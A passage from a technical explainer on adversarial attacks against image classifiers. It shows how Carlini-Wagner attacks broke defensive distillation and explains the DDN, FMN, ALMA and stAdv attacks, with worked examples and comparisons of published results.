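They ran JSMA on 100 images from each dataset, targeting each of the nine wrong classes, and stopped an attempt once it had changed more than 112 input values. On MNIST, distillation at T = 100 cut the attack's success rate from 95.89% to 0.45%, which Carlini and Wagner quote as "from 95% to 0.5%". On CIFAR-10, the rate fell from 87.89% to 5.11%. The defence lowered accuracy by at most 1.37 percentage points. Papernot and McDaniel (2016) reported in a follow-up, *On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation*, that it also stopped FGSM.

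As evidence of smoothness, Papernot and colleagues measured the gradients that an attacker would use. The mean gradient was below 10⁻⁴⁰ for 8 of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images without distillation, and for 7,908 of them with distillation at T = 100. They inferred that an attacker would need larger changes to fool the distilled network. They accepted that other attacks might still work but didn't see how an attacker who knew about the defence could exploit that knowledge.

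Gradients that small should have raised suspicion. The experiments used 32-bit arithmetic, which starts losing precision below about 10⁻³⁸ and rounds anything much below 10⁻⁴⁵ to zero. Either a smooth network or a saturated softmax can produce such small gradients.

### Why the earlier attacks failed

The softmax was saturated. During training at T = 100, the network divides its logits by 100 before turning them into probabilities, so it learns logits about 100 times as large in order to give confident answers. When T is set back to 1, the division disappears but the logits stay large. Carlini and Wagner found that the mean L1 norm of the logits, the sum of their absolute values, was 5.8 in an ordinary network and 482 in a distilled one.

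The two-pixel classifier shows what this does. Multiply its lead by 100, so that

g(x) = 100 · (3x₁ + 4x₂ − 2.5)

At the original image the lead is now 100 instead of 1, so the wrong class's probability drops from about 0.27 to 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴. The gradient of any loss that depends on that probability shrinks by roughly the same factor, and an attack that follows the probabilities stalls. But the decision boundary hasn't moved, so the classifier gives every image the same label as before and the nearest adversarial example is still 0.2 away.

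Carlini and Wagner attribute the failure of each earlier attack to these oversized logits. L-BFGS and DeepFool stop because the gradients of the network's output round to zero. In principle, the cross-entropy of the target class still has a nonzero gradient, but a program that computes the probability before taking its logarithm rounds the probability to zero first.

JSMA comes in two versions. The version Papernot and colleagues used against distillation uses probabilities and fails for the same reason as L-BFGS. The original version uses logits, so its gradients don't vanish, but it treats changes to all logits as equally important. Raising a very unlikely class's logit from −100 to −90 doesn't affect the prediction, while lowering the top class's logit from 10 to 0 can change it. If a pixel raises the target's logit by 10 but also raises the least likely class's logit by 15, JSMA rejects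 it. Larger logits make such irrelevant changes larger too, so JSMA rejects more of the pixels it needs.

Simple changes made some of these attacks work again. Shortly before the main paper, Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*, modified JSMA to divide the logits by T before the softmax, rank pixels by a simpler rule, and pick single pixels instead of pairs. On a distilled MNIST network, the modified attack reached its target for 96.4% of images and changed about 36 pixels on average. On an ordinary network, it succeeded for 86% and changed 45 pixels. They caution that the comparison is not entirely fair, because they had tuned the changes for distilled networks, but nothing in the results suggests that distillation made the network harder to fool.

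L-BFGS also works again when the logit loss replaces cross-entropy, which is a useful check because it changes only the loss. But distillation still stopped FGSM, even though dividing the logits by T should restore its gradients too. Carlini and Wagner say they can't explain why.

### The logit loss against distilled networks

The logit loss needs no change because it never passes through the softmax. In the scaled two-pixel example, the attack minimises s² + c · max(100 − 500s, 0), and the smallest c that reaches the boundary is 0.0008 instead of 0.08. The search over c adjusts for this, so the attack returns the same image as before.

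Real distillation retrains the network, so the boundary can move. To see how much, Carlini and Wagner ran all three attacks on MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks that they had distilled at T = 100. Every attack again succeeded on every image. These are the mean distances for a random target:

| Attack | MNIST, ordinary | MNIST, distilled | CIFAR-10, ordinary | CIFAR-10, distilled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
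| L0 | 16 | 19 | 13 | 15 |
| L2 | 1.76 | 2.2 | 0.33 | 0.60 |
| L∞ | 0.16 | 0.18 | 0.013 | 0.023 |

Carlini and Wagner conclude that distillation "added almost no value". That is fair for MNIST, where it raised the L2 distance by a quarter. On CIFAR-10 it raised the L2 and L∞ distances by about 80%, a noticeable relative increase. But changes averaging under three brightness steps per colour value still fooled the distilled network, and these results show nothing like a fall in attack success from 88% to 5%.

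The temperature experiment is stronger evidence against defensive distillation. Papernot and colleagues had found that JSMA's success on MNIST fell steadily as they raised the temperature, from 91% at T = 1 to about 25% at T = 5 and 0.45% at T = 100. Carlini and Wagner repeated the test and saw the same decline. They then ran their L2 attack on networks trained at temperatures from 1 to 100, and the mean distance to the nearest adversarial example they found had a correlation of −0.05 with temperature. If higher temperatures had made the networks more robust, that distance should have grown.

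### Transfer from an undefended network

Carlini and Wagner also broke distillation without using the distilled network's gradients. They made adversarial examples on an ordinary network and checked whether the distilled network misclassified them too. They raised the confidence parameter κ to make the examples more likely to transfer.

Carlini and Wagner first tested transfer between two ordinary MNIST networks, each trained on half of the training data. The share of adversarial examples that transferred rose roughly linearly as the margin κ increased from 0 to 20, where it levelled off near 100%. When the second network was distilled, transfer reached 100% only at κ = 40. Distillation therefore made transfer somewhat harder, but an attacker can overcome this by using a larger margin.

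The second break means that a defender can't fix distillation just by hiding the gradients more thoroughly. The transferred images would still work even if the logit loss gave no useful gradient. Carlini and Wagner therefore ask anyone proposing a defence to run a strong attack on it directly and to show that high-confidence examples from an undefended model don't transfer to it. A follow-up paper, *Extending Defensive Distillation* (2017), accepts that attackers can evade the original method and suggests a modified version. It counts distillation among the defences that cause gradient masking, which makes gradients useless to an attacker but leaves adversarial examples in place.

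Defensive distillation is now mainly a cautionary example, but researchers still use the L2 attack to test models and defences. *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) describes it as a stronger benchmark than FGSM that also needs more computation, and *Understanding Sensitivity of Differential Attention through the Lens of Adversarial Robustness* (2025) runs it alongside AutoAttack, a standard package of four attacks. The L2 attack is no longer an automatic choice for finding the smallest perturbation. *Adversarial Frontiers* (Scionis, Melis and colleagues, 2026) used seven minimum-norm attacks, including DDN but not Carlini-Wagner, to measure how quickly a model's accuracy falls as perturbations grow.

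## How the decoupled direction and norm attack works

Most of the computation in a Carlini-Wagner attack goes into finding the penalty weight c. When Rony and colleagues ran the attack on MNIST, the best c for each image ranged from 2⁻¹¹ (about 0.0005) to 2⁵ (32). Adversarially trained networks often needed a larger c. The attack needed 54,007 gradient calculations per image on average, even though it stopped early when a round made no more progress.

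DDN sets the direction and length of the perturbation separately, so it doesn't need the constant c used in the Carlini-Wagner attack. Gradients determine the direction. The length shrinks by 5% if the network currently misclassifies the image and grows by 5% if it doesn't. If the length is wrong at one step, DDN starts to correct it at the next, whereas a Carlini-Wagner attack can waste a whole round of up to 10,000 steps on a wrong c.

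### One step of the attack

Write x̃ for the current altered image and ε for the length that the attack currently wants the perturbation to have. In a fixed-budget attack ε never changes, but here it changes at every step, so "radius" is a better name for it than "budget". The attack starts from the original image, with δ = 0 and ε = 1, and then repeats five operations:

1. Compute the gradient of the cross-entropy loss at x̃ and rescale it to length α: g = α · ∇ₓL(x̃, y) / ‖∇ₓL(x̃, y)‖₂
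2. Add it to the perturbation: δ ← δ + g
3. Multiply ε by 1 − γ if the network misclassified x̃, and by 1 + γ if it didn't. Rony and colleagues use γ = 0.05.
4. Rescale the perturbation to length ε, which puts the new image on a sphere of that radius around the original: x̃ ← x + ε · δ / ‖δ‖₂
5. Clip every pixel to [0, 1] and round it to one of the 256 brightness levels.

After the last step, the attack returns the closest misclassified image it has found. A targeted version subtracts the gradient of the loss for the target class and shrinks the radius only when the network assigns the image to that class.

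This is close to PGD with an L2 budget, except for the third and fourth operations. PGD's projection only shortens perturbations that exceed the budget. DDN also stretches short ones, so the perturbation always has length ε before clipping and rounding.

The paper's pseudocode is slightly ambiguous because it never assigns the rescaled perturbation back to δ. Taken literally, it would let δ keep getting longer, so new gradients would hardly change its direction. But the paper's text and diagram start each step from the current image, and this section describes that version.

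The step size α starts at 1 and falls to 0.01 along a cosine curve, slowly at first, faster in the middle and slowly again at the end. A step of length 1 is large compared with the perturbations the attack is looking for, so the early steps can change the perturbation's direction completely. For example, if the perturbation has length 0.2 and the new gradient is at right angles to it, a step of length 1 turns it by 79 degrees, while a final step of length 0.01 turns it by only 3 degrees.

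When the sphere just touches the decision boundary, the gradient points the same way as the perturbation. Adding the gradient no longer changes the perturbation's direction, so only its length varies, and the image moves back and forth across the boundary. One step outwards and one step inwards multiply the radius by (1 + γ)(1 − γ) = 1 − γ², or 0.9975 for γ = 0.05. The radius therefore shrinks by only 0.25% every two steps, which makes the search much finer than the individual 5% changes.

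### Why cross-entropy does no harm here

DDN uses cross-entropy, although Carlini and Wagner preferred the logit loss. Rony and colleagues describe two difficulties with cross-entropy and explain why neither affects their attack.

Cross-entropy has no upper limit, so it can outweigh the distance in an objective that adds the two. The decoupled direction and norm (DDN) attack does not add them. It lengthens or shortens the perturbation based only on the predicted label, so once the image is misclassified, a higher loss does not affect this choice.

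The other difficulty is that the gradient is tiny at the original image and much larger near the boundary, so no single step size suits the whole path. DDN divides the gradient by its own length, which leaves only the direction. For an untargeted attack, the gradient is

∇ₓL = Σⱼ≠ᵧ F(x)ⱼ · (∇Z(x)ⱼ − ∇Z(x)ᵧ)

Each term in the sum is the direction that most increases one wrong class's score relative to the correct class's, weighted by the wrong class's probability. Suppose three wrong classes have probabilities of 0.0008, 0.0001 and 0.0001. The gradient is very short, but rescaling changes only its length, so the first class keeps 80% of the weight, the same share it would have with probabilities of 0.4, 0.05 and 0.05.

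Normalising the gradient doesn't help if the computer has already rounded it to zero, as can happen with a defensively distilled network. The logit loss is safer in that case, and some of DDN's successors use it. Normalisation is still in use, and Cinà and colleagues found it, or a similar method, in nearly all of the best attacks in their benchmark. None of those attacks used a fixed step size.

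### Where the 5% comes from

Rony and colleagues chose γ so that 100 steps would be enough to find even the smallest possible change to an ordinary image file. That change alters one colour value by one brightness level and has an L2 norm of 1/255. Because the attack rounds its images, a change of anything between 0.5 and 1.5 levels becomes a change of one level. The radius must therefore be able to fall below 1.5/255, which is about 0.0059. If it shrinks at each of K steps, this requires

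ε₀(1 − γ)ᴷ < 1.5/255, or γ > 1 − (1.5 / (255 ε₀))^(1/K)

With ε₀ = 1 and K = 100, the right-hand side is 0.0501, hence the choice of 0.05. Strictly, 0.05 is slightly too small, and the first step increases the radius because the network still classifies the original image correctly. After 100 steps the radius can shrink only to 0.0065, or 1.7 levels, but hardly any image is fragile enough for this to matter.

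For 1,000 steps, the same formula allows a γ of about 0.005, but Rony and colleagues kept 0.05 in all their experiments. A larger γ lets the attack reach distant boundaries in fewer steps. With a γ of 0.05, the radius takes 20 steps to grow from 1 to just past 2.6, roughly the median distance they measured for an MNIST network after adversarial training with DDN.

### The two-pixel image again

In the two-pixel example, the nearest point on the boundary is at distance 0.2, in the direction (−3, −4). DDN starts at (0.5, 0.5) with ε = 1. The network classifies the original image correctly, so DDN first raises the radius to 1.05. The normalised gradient is (−0.6, −0.8), so the new image would be (−0.13, −0.34). Both values are below the valid pixel range, so DDN clips them to 0. This gives a black image at distance 0.71 from the original, which the network misclassifies.

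From then on the radius shrinks by 5% a step. Clipping interferes for the first ten steps and leaves the perturbation pointing in a slightly wrong direction, because it shortens the change to the second pixel more than the change to the first. Once the radius is small enough for clipping to stop, each new gradient turns the perturbation closer to (−3, −4), and the rest of the search takes place along that line. These are some of the steps in a run of 100, without rounding:

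| Step | Radius | Lead of the correct class | Classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 33 | 0.2034 | −0.017 | wrong |
| 34 | 0.1932 | 0.034 | right |
| 35 | 0.2029 | −0.014 | wrong |
| 45 | 0.2004 | −0.002 | wrong |
| 47 | 0.1999 | 0.001 | right |
| 48 | 0.2099 | −0.049 | wrong |
| 86 | 0.2001 | −0.001 | wrong |

Between steps 33 and 45, the radius alternates between a value just above 0.2 and one about 5% lower, and both values gradually shrink. At step 47, even the higher value is below 0.2. The classifier then labels the image correctly twice in a row, so the radius grows twice in a row and the decline starts again from 0.21. The best image comes at step 86, at distance 0.2001, which is within 0.1% of the minimum. The last image isn't necessarily the best, so the attack has to store the best one it finds.

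With rounding, the closest misclassified image along this line has brightness levels of 97 and 86 and a distance of 0.202. That is slightly further away, but the attack has checked the label of the rounded image, so it doesn't need the repair that Carlini and Wagner carry out after their search.

### Untargeted results

Rony and colleagues compared DDN with DeepFool and with their own port of the Carlini-Wagner L2 attack. They used 1,000 images from each of three datasets. The ImageNet classifier was again Inception v3. The table gives the mean L2 distance over successful attacks, the success rate and the total time for all 1,000 images on one graphics card. "9 × 10,000" means nine rounds of the search for c with up to 10,000 steps each.

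| Attack | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini-Wagner, 9 × 10,000 | 1.396, 100%, 857 s | 0.154, 100%, 1,793 s | 0.469, 100%, 127,756 s |
| Carlini-Wagner, 1 × 100 | 1.592, 99.4%, 1.7 s | 0.173, 99.8%, 4.6 s | 0.986, 100%, 287 s |
| DDN, 100 steps | 1.456, 100%, 1.5 s | 0.150, 100%, 4.7 s | 0.383, 99.6%, 594 s |
| DDN, 300 steps | 1.436, 100%, 4.5 s | 0.149, 100%, 14 s | 0.375, 100%, 1,779 s |
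| DDN, 1,000 steps | 1.424, 100%, 15 s | 0.148, 100%, 48 s | 0.362, 100%, 5,934 s |
| DeepFool | 1.969, 75.4% | 0.180, 99.7% | 0.380, 98.5% |

On ImageNet, DDN took under ten minutes to run 100 steps, while the full Carlini-Wagner attack took more than 35 hours. DDN makes most of its progress in those first 100 steps. Running it for 1,000 steps instead reduced the mean distance by only 2% on MNIST and 6% on ImageNet, though 100 steps left four of the 1,000 ImageNet photographs correctly classified.

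When limited to 100 steps, the Carlini-Wagner attack produced larger perturbations than DDN on all three datasets, and on ImageNet they were more than twice as large. Rony and colleagues had searched for the best Carlini-Wagner step size and c on each dataset, while DDN used the same settings throughout. Splitting the 100 steps into four rounds, to allow a short search for c, increased the Carlini-Wagner attack's mean distance further.

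The results for perturbation size are more mixed. The full Carlini-Wagner attack found slightly smaller changes than DDN on MNIST, by 4% against 100 steps of DDN and by 2% against 1,000. DDN did slightly better on CIFAR-10. The difference was large only on ImageNet, where the Carlini-Wagner figure looks too high. An untargeted attack should do at least as well as Carlini and Wagner's own attack did on the easiest target, where the mean perturbation was 0.32, but the port needed 0.469. The two papers used different photographs, so the figures can't be compared exactly. Early stopping may also have hurt the port by ending its search after about 21,000 of a possible 90,000 gradients per image.

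DeepFool's results are another reason to doubt that DDN had found the minimum on ImageNet. DeepFool's median distance was 0.266, even counting its failures as very large perturbations, while DDN's was 0.319 with 1,000 steps. Rounding could explain part of the difference. A rounded perturbation changes each colour value by at least one level or not at all, so one of length 0.319 can alter at most about 6,600 of the 268,000 values in an Inception v3 image. An attack that doesn't round can spread its change over all of them.

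### Targeted results

The targeted tests covered all nine wrong classes on MNIST and CIFAR-10, and 100 random classes per image on ImageNet. The first figure in each cell is the mean distance over all targets, and the second is the mean distance for each image's hardest target.

| Attack | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini-Wagner, 9 × 10,000 | 1.948, 2.537 | 0.280, 0.391 | 0.96, 2.22 |
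| DDN, 100 steps | 1.976, 2.601 | 0.293, 0.417 | 1.026, 1.707 |
| DDN, 1,000 steps | 1.951, 2.535 | 0.287, 0.405 | 0.844, 1.224 |

Both attacks reached every target on MNIST and CIFAR-10. On ImageNet, DDN missed 0.02% of all targets and 0.5% of the hardest ones with 100 steps, and missed none with 300 steps.

The Carlini-Wagner attack is slightly better on CIFAR-10 here, and the two are nearly equal on MNIST after 1,000 steps of DDN. Rony and colleagues write that 100 steps of DDN outperform Carlini-Wagner on ImageNet, which is true for the hardest targets, but DDN's average over all targets was higher (1.026 against 0.96). The Carlini-Wagner figures for ImageNet also come from the original paper, which used different photographs and different random classes. Running all 100,000 attacks at the speed of the untargeted test would have taken about five months on the same graphics card.

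Running only a few steps hurts the Carlini-Wagner attack more when the target class is hard to reach. With 100 steps and a fixed c, it reached the hardest target for only 32% of MNIST and 66% of ImageNet images. The best single c for a whole dataset is too small for many of these images, so the attack stops short of the decision boundary. DDN instead keeps increasing its radius until the label changes.

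DDN was part of the entry that won the untargeted track of the NIPS 2018 Adversarial Vision Challenge and came third in the targeted track, although competitors had no access to the gradients of the models they attacked. DDN's speed also made it practical to train networks on minimum-norm examples.

One later result seems to contradict these success rates. In *Defense-friendly Images in Adversarial Attacks*, Pestana, Liu and colleagues (2020) ran DDN for 20, 40 and 60 steps on undefended ImageNet networks. Three small networks, MobileNet, ShuffleNet and MNASNet, still classified between 70% and 78% of the attacked images correctly. Too few steps is an unlikely cause, because each network's accuracy was exactly the same after 20 steps as after 60. Too few steps should also make the perturbations too large rather than make the attack fail, because with the standard settings the radius can't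 be below 0.39 after 20 steps, and the average ImageNet image needs less than that. The paper mentions generating adversarial images only for VGG, ResNet and DenseNet. If the small networks were tested on those images, the figures measure how poorly minimal perturbations transfer between networks.

### Fast Minimum-Norm: the same idea for other norms

DDN only works for the L2 norm. Its rescaling can't control the L0 norm, for example, because making a perturbation longer or shorter doesn't change the number of pixels it alters. *Fast Minimum-norm Adversarial Attacks through Adaptive Norm Constraints* (Pintor, Brendel and colleagues, 2021) introduced FMN, which keeps DDN's alternation between a gradient step and a change of radius but replaces the rest. FMN handles the L0, L1 (the sum of the absolute changes), L2 and L∞ norms.

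Like PGD's projection, FMN's shortens only perturbations that are too long. Pintor and colleagues say that rescaling at every step keeps an attack from exploring its surroundings, especially under norms that favour changing few pixels. For L0, the projection keeps as many of the largest changes as the radius allows and sets the rest to zero.

The attack also follows the difference in logits instead of cross-entropy, because saturation affects it less. This allows FMN to estimate the radius instead of starting from 1. Until it finds a first adversarial example, it treats the classifier as linear and sets

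ε = ‖δ‖ₚ + g(x̃) / ‖∇g(x̃)‖_q

Here g is the lead of the correct class, and the norm in the denominator is the "dual" of the norm the attack minimizes. L2 is its own dual, and the dual of L∞ is L1. In the two-pixel example the lead is 1 and its gradient is (3, 4), so the first estimates are 1/5 for L2 and 1/7 for L∞, which are the exact distances to the boundary. For L2, DDN needed 33 steps to reach 0.203. A real network isn't linear, so the estimate will be off. Once FMN has found an adversarial example, it adjusts the radius by a percentage, as DDN does.

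That percentage shrinks during the run, from 5% or 30% at the start to 0.01% at the end, which damps the oscillation around the boundary. A jump like DDN's from 0.1999 back to 0.2099 in the example would be much smaller late in an FMN run. FMN can also start from an image of another class. It first uses a ten-step binary search to look for the boundary between the two images, then tries to reduce the distance.

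For L2, these changes brought only a modest improvement. Pintor and colleagues tested seven MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks, six of them defended, with about 1,000 queries per run. When they chose the best settings separately for each image, FMN had the smaller median distance on five networks, DDN had it on one, and they tied on one. With one setting for a whole dataset, which is how most people would use the attacks, each had the smaller median on three. FMN did much better on an MNIST network with L∞ adversarial training (1.42 against 2.01), and DDN did much better on one trained for certified robustness (1.15 against 1.56). Pintor and colleagues suspect that noisy gradients and flat regions near the original images make FMN less effective on such networks. DDN was also slightly faster per query. FMN brought larger gains for other norms, especially L1, where it found smaller perturbations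 than its competitors on nearly every network.

In a later version, *HO-FMN*, Mura, Floris and colleagues (2024) made the loss, the optimiser and the step-size schedule interchangeable and automated the choice of settings for each network. Their method runs the attack with a few different settings, records the median distance each time, and fits a statistical model that predicts the median for untried settings. It then uses the model to choose which settings to try next. They also dropped the initial estimate of the radius, which had saved some queries at the start but barely changed the final result. On 12 defended networks, their version found smaller perturbations than the attacks they compared it with. Unlike DDN, which uses fixed settings, it has to be tuned again for every new network.

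### ALMA: a penalty weight that changes at every step

In *Augmented Lagrangian Adversarial Attacks*, Rony, Granger and colleagues (2020) brought back the penalty that DDN had removed. Unlike a sphere, a penalty works with any distance that has a gradient. Their attack, ALMA, can minimise the L1 or L2 norm, as well as measures closer to human vision, such as the colour-difference formula CIEDE2000 and LPIPS, which compares the features that a neural network extracts from two images. The penalty's weight is again difficult to set, so ALMA adjusts it after every step instead of restarting the attack with a new one.

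The attack minimises D(x + δ, x) + P(d, ρ, μ), where D is the distance and P is a penalty on d, a scaled version of the logit lead:

d = (Z(x̃)ᵧ − maxᵢ≠ᵧ Z(x̃)ᵢ) / (Z₍₁₎ − Z₍₃₎)

Z₍₁₎ and Z₍₃₎ are the highest and third-highest logits. If the logits are 5, 3 and 1 and the first class is correct, d is 2/4 = 0.5. Multiplying all logits by 100, as defensive distillation roughly does, leaves d unchanged.

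The number μ plays the role of c. It is the slope of the penalty at the decision boundary, where d = 0, and ρ controls how quickly the slope changes on either side:

P = μd + μρd² + ρ²d³/6 if d ≥ 0, and P = μd / (1 − ρd) if d < 0

After each step, ALMA computes the slope at the current d and moves the weight μ towards it. With μ = ρ = 1, the slope is 2.125 at d = 0.5 and 0.44 at d = −0.5. The weight therefore rises while the label is correct and falls once it is wrong, much as DDN's radius does.

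Textbook versions of the augmented Lagrangian method nearly solve the whole problem before each change of μ. That was too slow for an attack of a few hundred steps, so Rony and colleagues update the image and μ together. In their first attempts, μ jumped to very high values and the perturbation grew with it. ALMA therefore moves μ only part of the way to the new slope (a tenth of the way in runs of 1,000 steps). In the example, μ would go from 1 to 1.11 or 0.94. On one MNIST digit, this smoothing reduced the final distance from 2.13 to 1.71. ALMA also raises ρ by 20% if ten steps pass without an adversarial example or much progress towards one.

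The ALMA paper compares the L2 attacks on several ordinary and defended networks for each dataset. These are the median distances and success rates, both as geometric means over the networks:

| Attack | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini-Wagner, 9 × 1,000 | no median, 40.2% | 0.40, 100% | 0.57, 99.8% |
| DDN, 1,000 steps | 1.61, 99.8% | 0.42, 100% | 0.50, 99.9% |
| FMN, 1,000 steps | 1.77, 96.0% | 0.40, 99.8% | 0.36, 99.6% |
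| ALMA, 1,000 steps | 1.61, 100% | 0.38, 100% | 0.35, 100% |

The 40.2% for Carlini-Wagner on MNIST is mainly due to one network with certified training, on which the attack succeeded only 3% of the time. Running ten times as many steps per round didn't help. Of the four attacks, only ALMA succeeded on every image, and DDN's perturbations on ImageNet were over 40% larger than ALMA's. But with just 100 steps, DDN was clearly better than ALMA on MNIST, at 1.86 against 2.38.

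Other tests rank the attacks differently. When every attack had the same query limit, Cinà and colleagues later listed DDN first among L2 attacks on both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. The best attack also varies between images, so Scionis and colleagues run several and keep the smallest perturbation found for each image. They give some of these attacks only 100 or 200 queries because more would rarely improve the result.

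## Attacks that move pixels instead of changing their values

stAdv, an attack built by Xiao and colleagues, warps the image slightly, whereas Carlini-Wagner, DDN and their successors add a perturbation δ and keep it small. Warping still changes pixel values, because each pixel now shows a slightly different part of the image, but stAdv doesn't measure or limit that change.

### The flow field

The flow field has one displacement vector (Δu, Δv) for each pixel of the altered image. With a vector of (0.25, 0), the pixel in column 10 and row 5 takes its value from column 10.25 of the same row. A CIFAR-10 image has 1,024 pixels, so the attack searches over 2,048 numbers, while Carlini-Wagner and DDN can change 3,072 colour values.

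Column 10.25 lies between two pixels. The attack therefore uses bilinear interpolation, which mixes the four pixels around a point and gives the nearer ones more weight:

x′ᵢ = Σ_q x_q · (1 − |u − u_q|) · (1 − |v − v_q|)

Here (u, v) is the point from which pixel i takes its value, and q runs over the four pixels around that point. In the example, the pixel in column 10 has a weight of 0.75, the one in column 11 has 0.25, and the two in the next row have 0.

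The weights are nonnegative and add up to 1, so the new value lies between the darkest and the brightest of the four pixels. The image's values therefore stay between black and white, so stAdv needs neither clipping nor the tanh substitution of the Carlini-Wagner attack.

The formula also has a gradient, so backpropagation can continue from the pixel values to the displacements. When the point moves to the right, the new value changes at a rate equal to the difference between the pixels on its right and its left. In an area of uniform colour this difference is zero, and moving pixels has no effect. A flow field therefore cannot change a completely black image, whereas Carlini and Wagner could alter one until their network classified it as any digit they chose.

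The largest displacements that Xiao and colleagues found usually lay along the outlines of digits and objects, which fits this dependence on edges. In a photograph of a mountain bike, nearly 90% of the flow was on the bike, whether the target class was goldfish, Maltese dog or tabby cat.

### The objective

The attack looks for the flow field f that solves

minimise L_adv(x, f) + τ · L_flow(f)

L_adv is the Carlini-Wagner logit loss, computed on the warped image x′. The paper has κ where Carlini and Wagner have −κ, probably by mistake. With κ = 10, the printed version would stop falling once the target class's logit was within 10 of the highest other logit, so minimizing it would not require the label to change. The two versions are the same at κ = 0, the value Xiao and colleagues used.

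L_flow is the smoothness penalty. It compares the displacement of each pixel p with those of its neighbours q and adds up the lengths of the differences:

L_flow = Σ_p Σ_q √( (Δu_p − Δu_q)² + (Δv_p − Δv_q)² )

If one pixel moves by 0.25 while its four neighbours stay where they are, the sum counts each of the four differences twice, once for each pixel in the pair, so the penalty is 8 × 0.25 = 2.

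The weight τ sets how much such distortion counts relative to misclassification. Xiao and colleagues set it to 0.05, so the penalty of 2 adds 0.1 to the loss. The lone pixel's move therefore lowers the loss only if it reduces the target's deficit by more than 0.1 logits. A large τ has the same effect as a small c in the Carlini-Wagner attack. For a set of example images in the paper's appendix, Xiao and colleagues tried values of τ from 0.0005 to 0.05 to find the least deformation that still fooled the classifier.

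"Smooth" has a fairly loose meaning here, because the penalty limits the total amount of stretching but doesn't force the stretching to be gradual. It adds up lengths instead of squared lengths, so a sudden jump of one pixel between two neighbours adds as much to the penalty as ten successive steps of 0.1.

The solver is L-BFGS, which Szegedy and colleagues used for the earliest minimum-norm attack. Unlike that attack, this one needs no limits on the variables, because a displacement can take any value.

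### A quarter of a pixel

A small example shows how little this penalty has to do with the usual norms. Take a row of pixels that crosses from black to white:

0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 1

Now give every pixel the displacement (0.25, 0). The third pixel takes three quarters of its value from itself and one quarter from its white neighbour, so the row becomes

0, 0, 0.25, 1, 1, 1

The edge has moved a quarter of a pixel to the left, which hardly anyone would notice. But the third pixel has changed by 0.25, about eight times the L∞ budget of 8/255 that researchers often use for CIFAR-10. If the edge runs from top to bottom of a 32 by 32 colour image, 96 colour values change by 0.25 each, and the L2 distance is √(96 × 0.0625), or about 2.45. The Carlini-Wagner attack needed an average L2 distance of 0.33 to reach a random target class on CIFAR-10.

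The smoothness penalty for this shift is zero because every pixel has the same displacement, and it would also be zero for a shift of three whole pixels. If a CIFAR-10 image rotates by 30 degrees, however, the displacements of any two neighbouring pixels differ by about 0.52, and with τ = 0.05 the total weighted penalty is about 100. The logits of the ordinary network that Carlini and Wagner measured had absolute values adding up to only 5.8 on average, so no gain in the logit loss could offset the penalty for such a rotation. stAdv can therefore bend or rotate an image only slightly.

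### Success rates and the size of the flow

Xiao and colleagues attacked three MNIST networks and made them predict the target class for 99.95%, 99.98% and 100% of images. On CIFAR-10, the success rate was 99.56% for a network with 0.47 million parameters and 98.84% for one with 46 million.

Later researchers obtained similar success rates with stAdv on undefended networks. Aydin, Sen and colleagues (2021) wrote their own version of the attack for *Imperceptible Adversarial Examples by Spatial Chroma-Shift* and fooled a CIFAR-10 network on 97.3% of images. In *SSTA*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2024) report a 100% success rate for stAdv on five ImageNet networks, two of which were vision transformers, a newer design than the convolutional networks in the original tests.

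Xiao and colleagues report that the pixels moved by a root-mean-square distance of 0.052 on MNIST, 0.0028 on CIFAR-10 and 0.00021 on ImageNet photographs, but they give no unit. The unit can't be pixels, because displacements that small could change an ImageNet photograph by an L2 distance of at most about 0.16, while the Carlini-Wagner attack needed 0.96 on average to reach a random target on the same network, Inception v3. The figures may be fractions of the image's width, in which case typical displacements would be about 1.5 pixels on MNIST, 0.09 on CIFAR-10 and 0.06 on ImageNet.

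### Whether people notice

Xiao and colleagues made 600 altered ImageNet photographs for a human study. The 93 participants saw each altered photograph next to its original for two seconds, then chose the more realistic one. They picked the altered image in 47.01% of 2,740 judgements, compared with the 50% expected if they could not tell the images apart.

Two seconds is a short time to look at an image, and an image can look realistic while differing visibly from the original. In later studies, people judged whether the two images were the same, and the results depend heavily on how long they could look.

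Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi (2020), in *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness*, showed participants an original image and its stAdv version one after the other, for a second each. They ran stAdv with three different limits on the flow, and participants called the images different in 8%, 17% and 37% of cases. Participants also called identical images different in 4.1% of cases.

Aydin and colleagues set no time limit and left both images on the screen. Their participants judged the stAdv image to be the same as the original 50.51% of the time, compared with 87.01% when the images were identical. The study used only ten photographs.

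Liu and colleagues gave participants 100 seconds per image and let them zoom in, and they spotted more than 90% of the stAdv images. However, these images were probably more distorted than necessary. Their mean distance from the originals in LPIPS, the feature-based measure, was 0.16. Aydin and colleagues measured 0.021 for stAdv on photographs from the same collection, even though their attacks had to reach particular target classes, which is harder. The two groups attacked different networks, but that seems unlikely to explain a nearly eightfold difference.

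People will therefore usually miss the change in an stAdv image at a glance but often find it when they compare the image carefully with the original. None of the four studies asked participants what the picture showed, although a bicycle with a visibly wobbly outline is still recognizable as a bicycle.

### Networks trained on pixel attacks

Adversarial training, the most successful defence at the time, trains a network on adversarial examples generated during training. Xiao and colleagues tested three versions. One uses examples from FGSM, another uses examples from PGD, and the third, ensemble adversarial training, also uses examples made against other networks. All the adversarial examples used in training stayed within an L∞ limit of 0.3 on MNIST and 8/255 on CIFAR-10.

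The table shows how often each attack succeeded. The ranges cover three networks on MNIST and two on CIFAR-10.

| Dataset and training | FGSM | Carlini-Wagner | stAdv |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, FGSM training | 3–6% | 1–5% | 30–50% |
| MNIST, ensemble training | 1–3% | 1–4% | 29–48% |
| MNIST, PGD training | 2–9% | 1–3% | 28–50% |
| CIFAR-10, FGSM training | 5–13% | 8–12% | 32–43% |
| CIFAR-10, ensemble training | 5–10% | 8–10% | 30–37% |
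| CIFAR-10, PGD training | 15–23% | 14–21% | 32–49% |

Xiao and colleagues write that the defences kept the success rates of FGSM and Carlini-Wagner below 10%, which is true on MNIST but not on CIFAR-10. Some of the CIFAR-10 successes may be ordinary errors, if the count includes every wrong label. In later studies, PGD-trained networks misclassified 13% to 20% of unaltered CIFAR-10 images.

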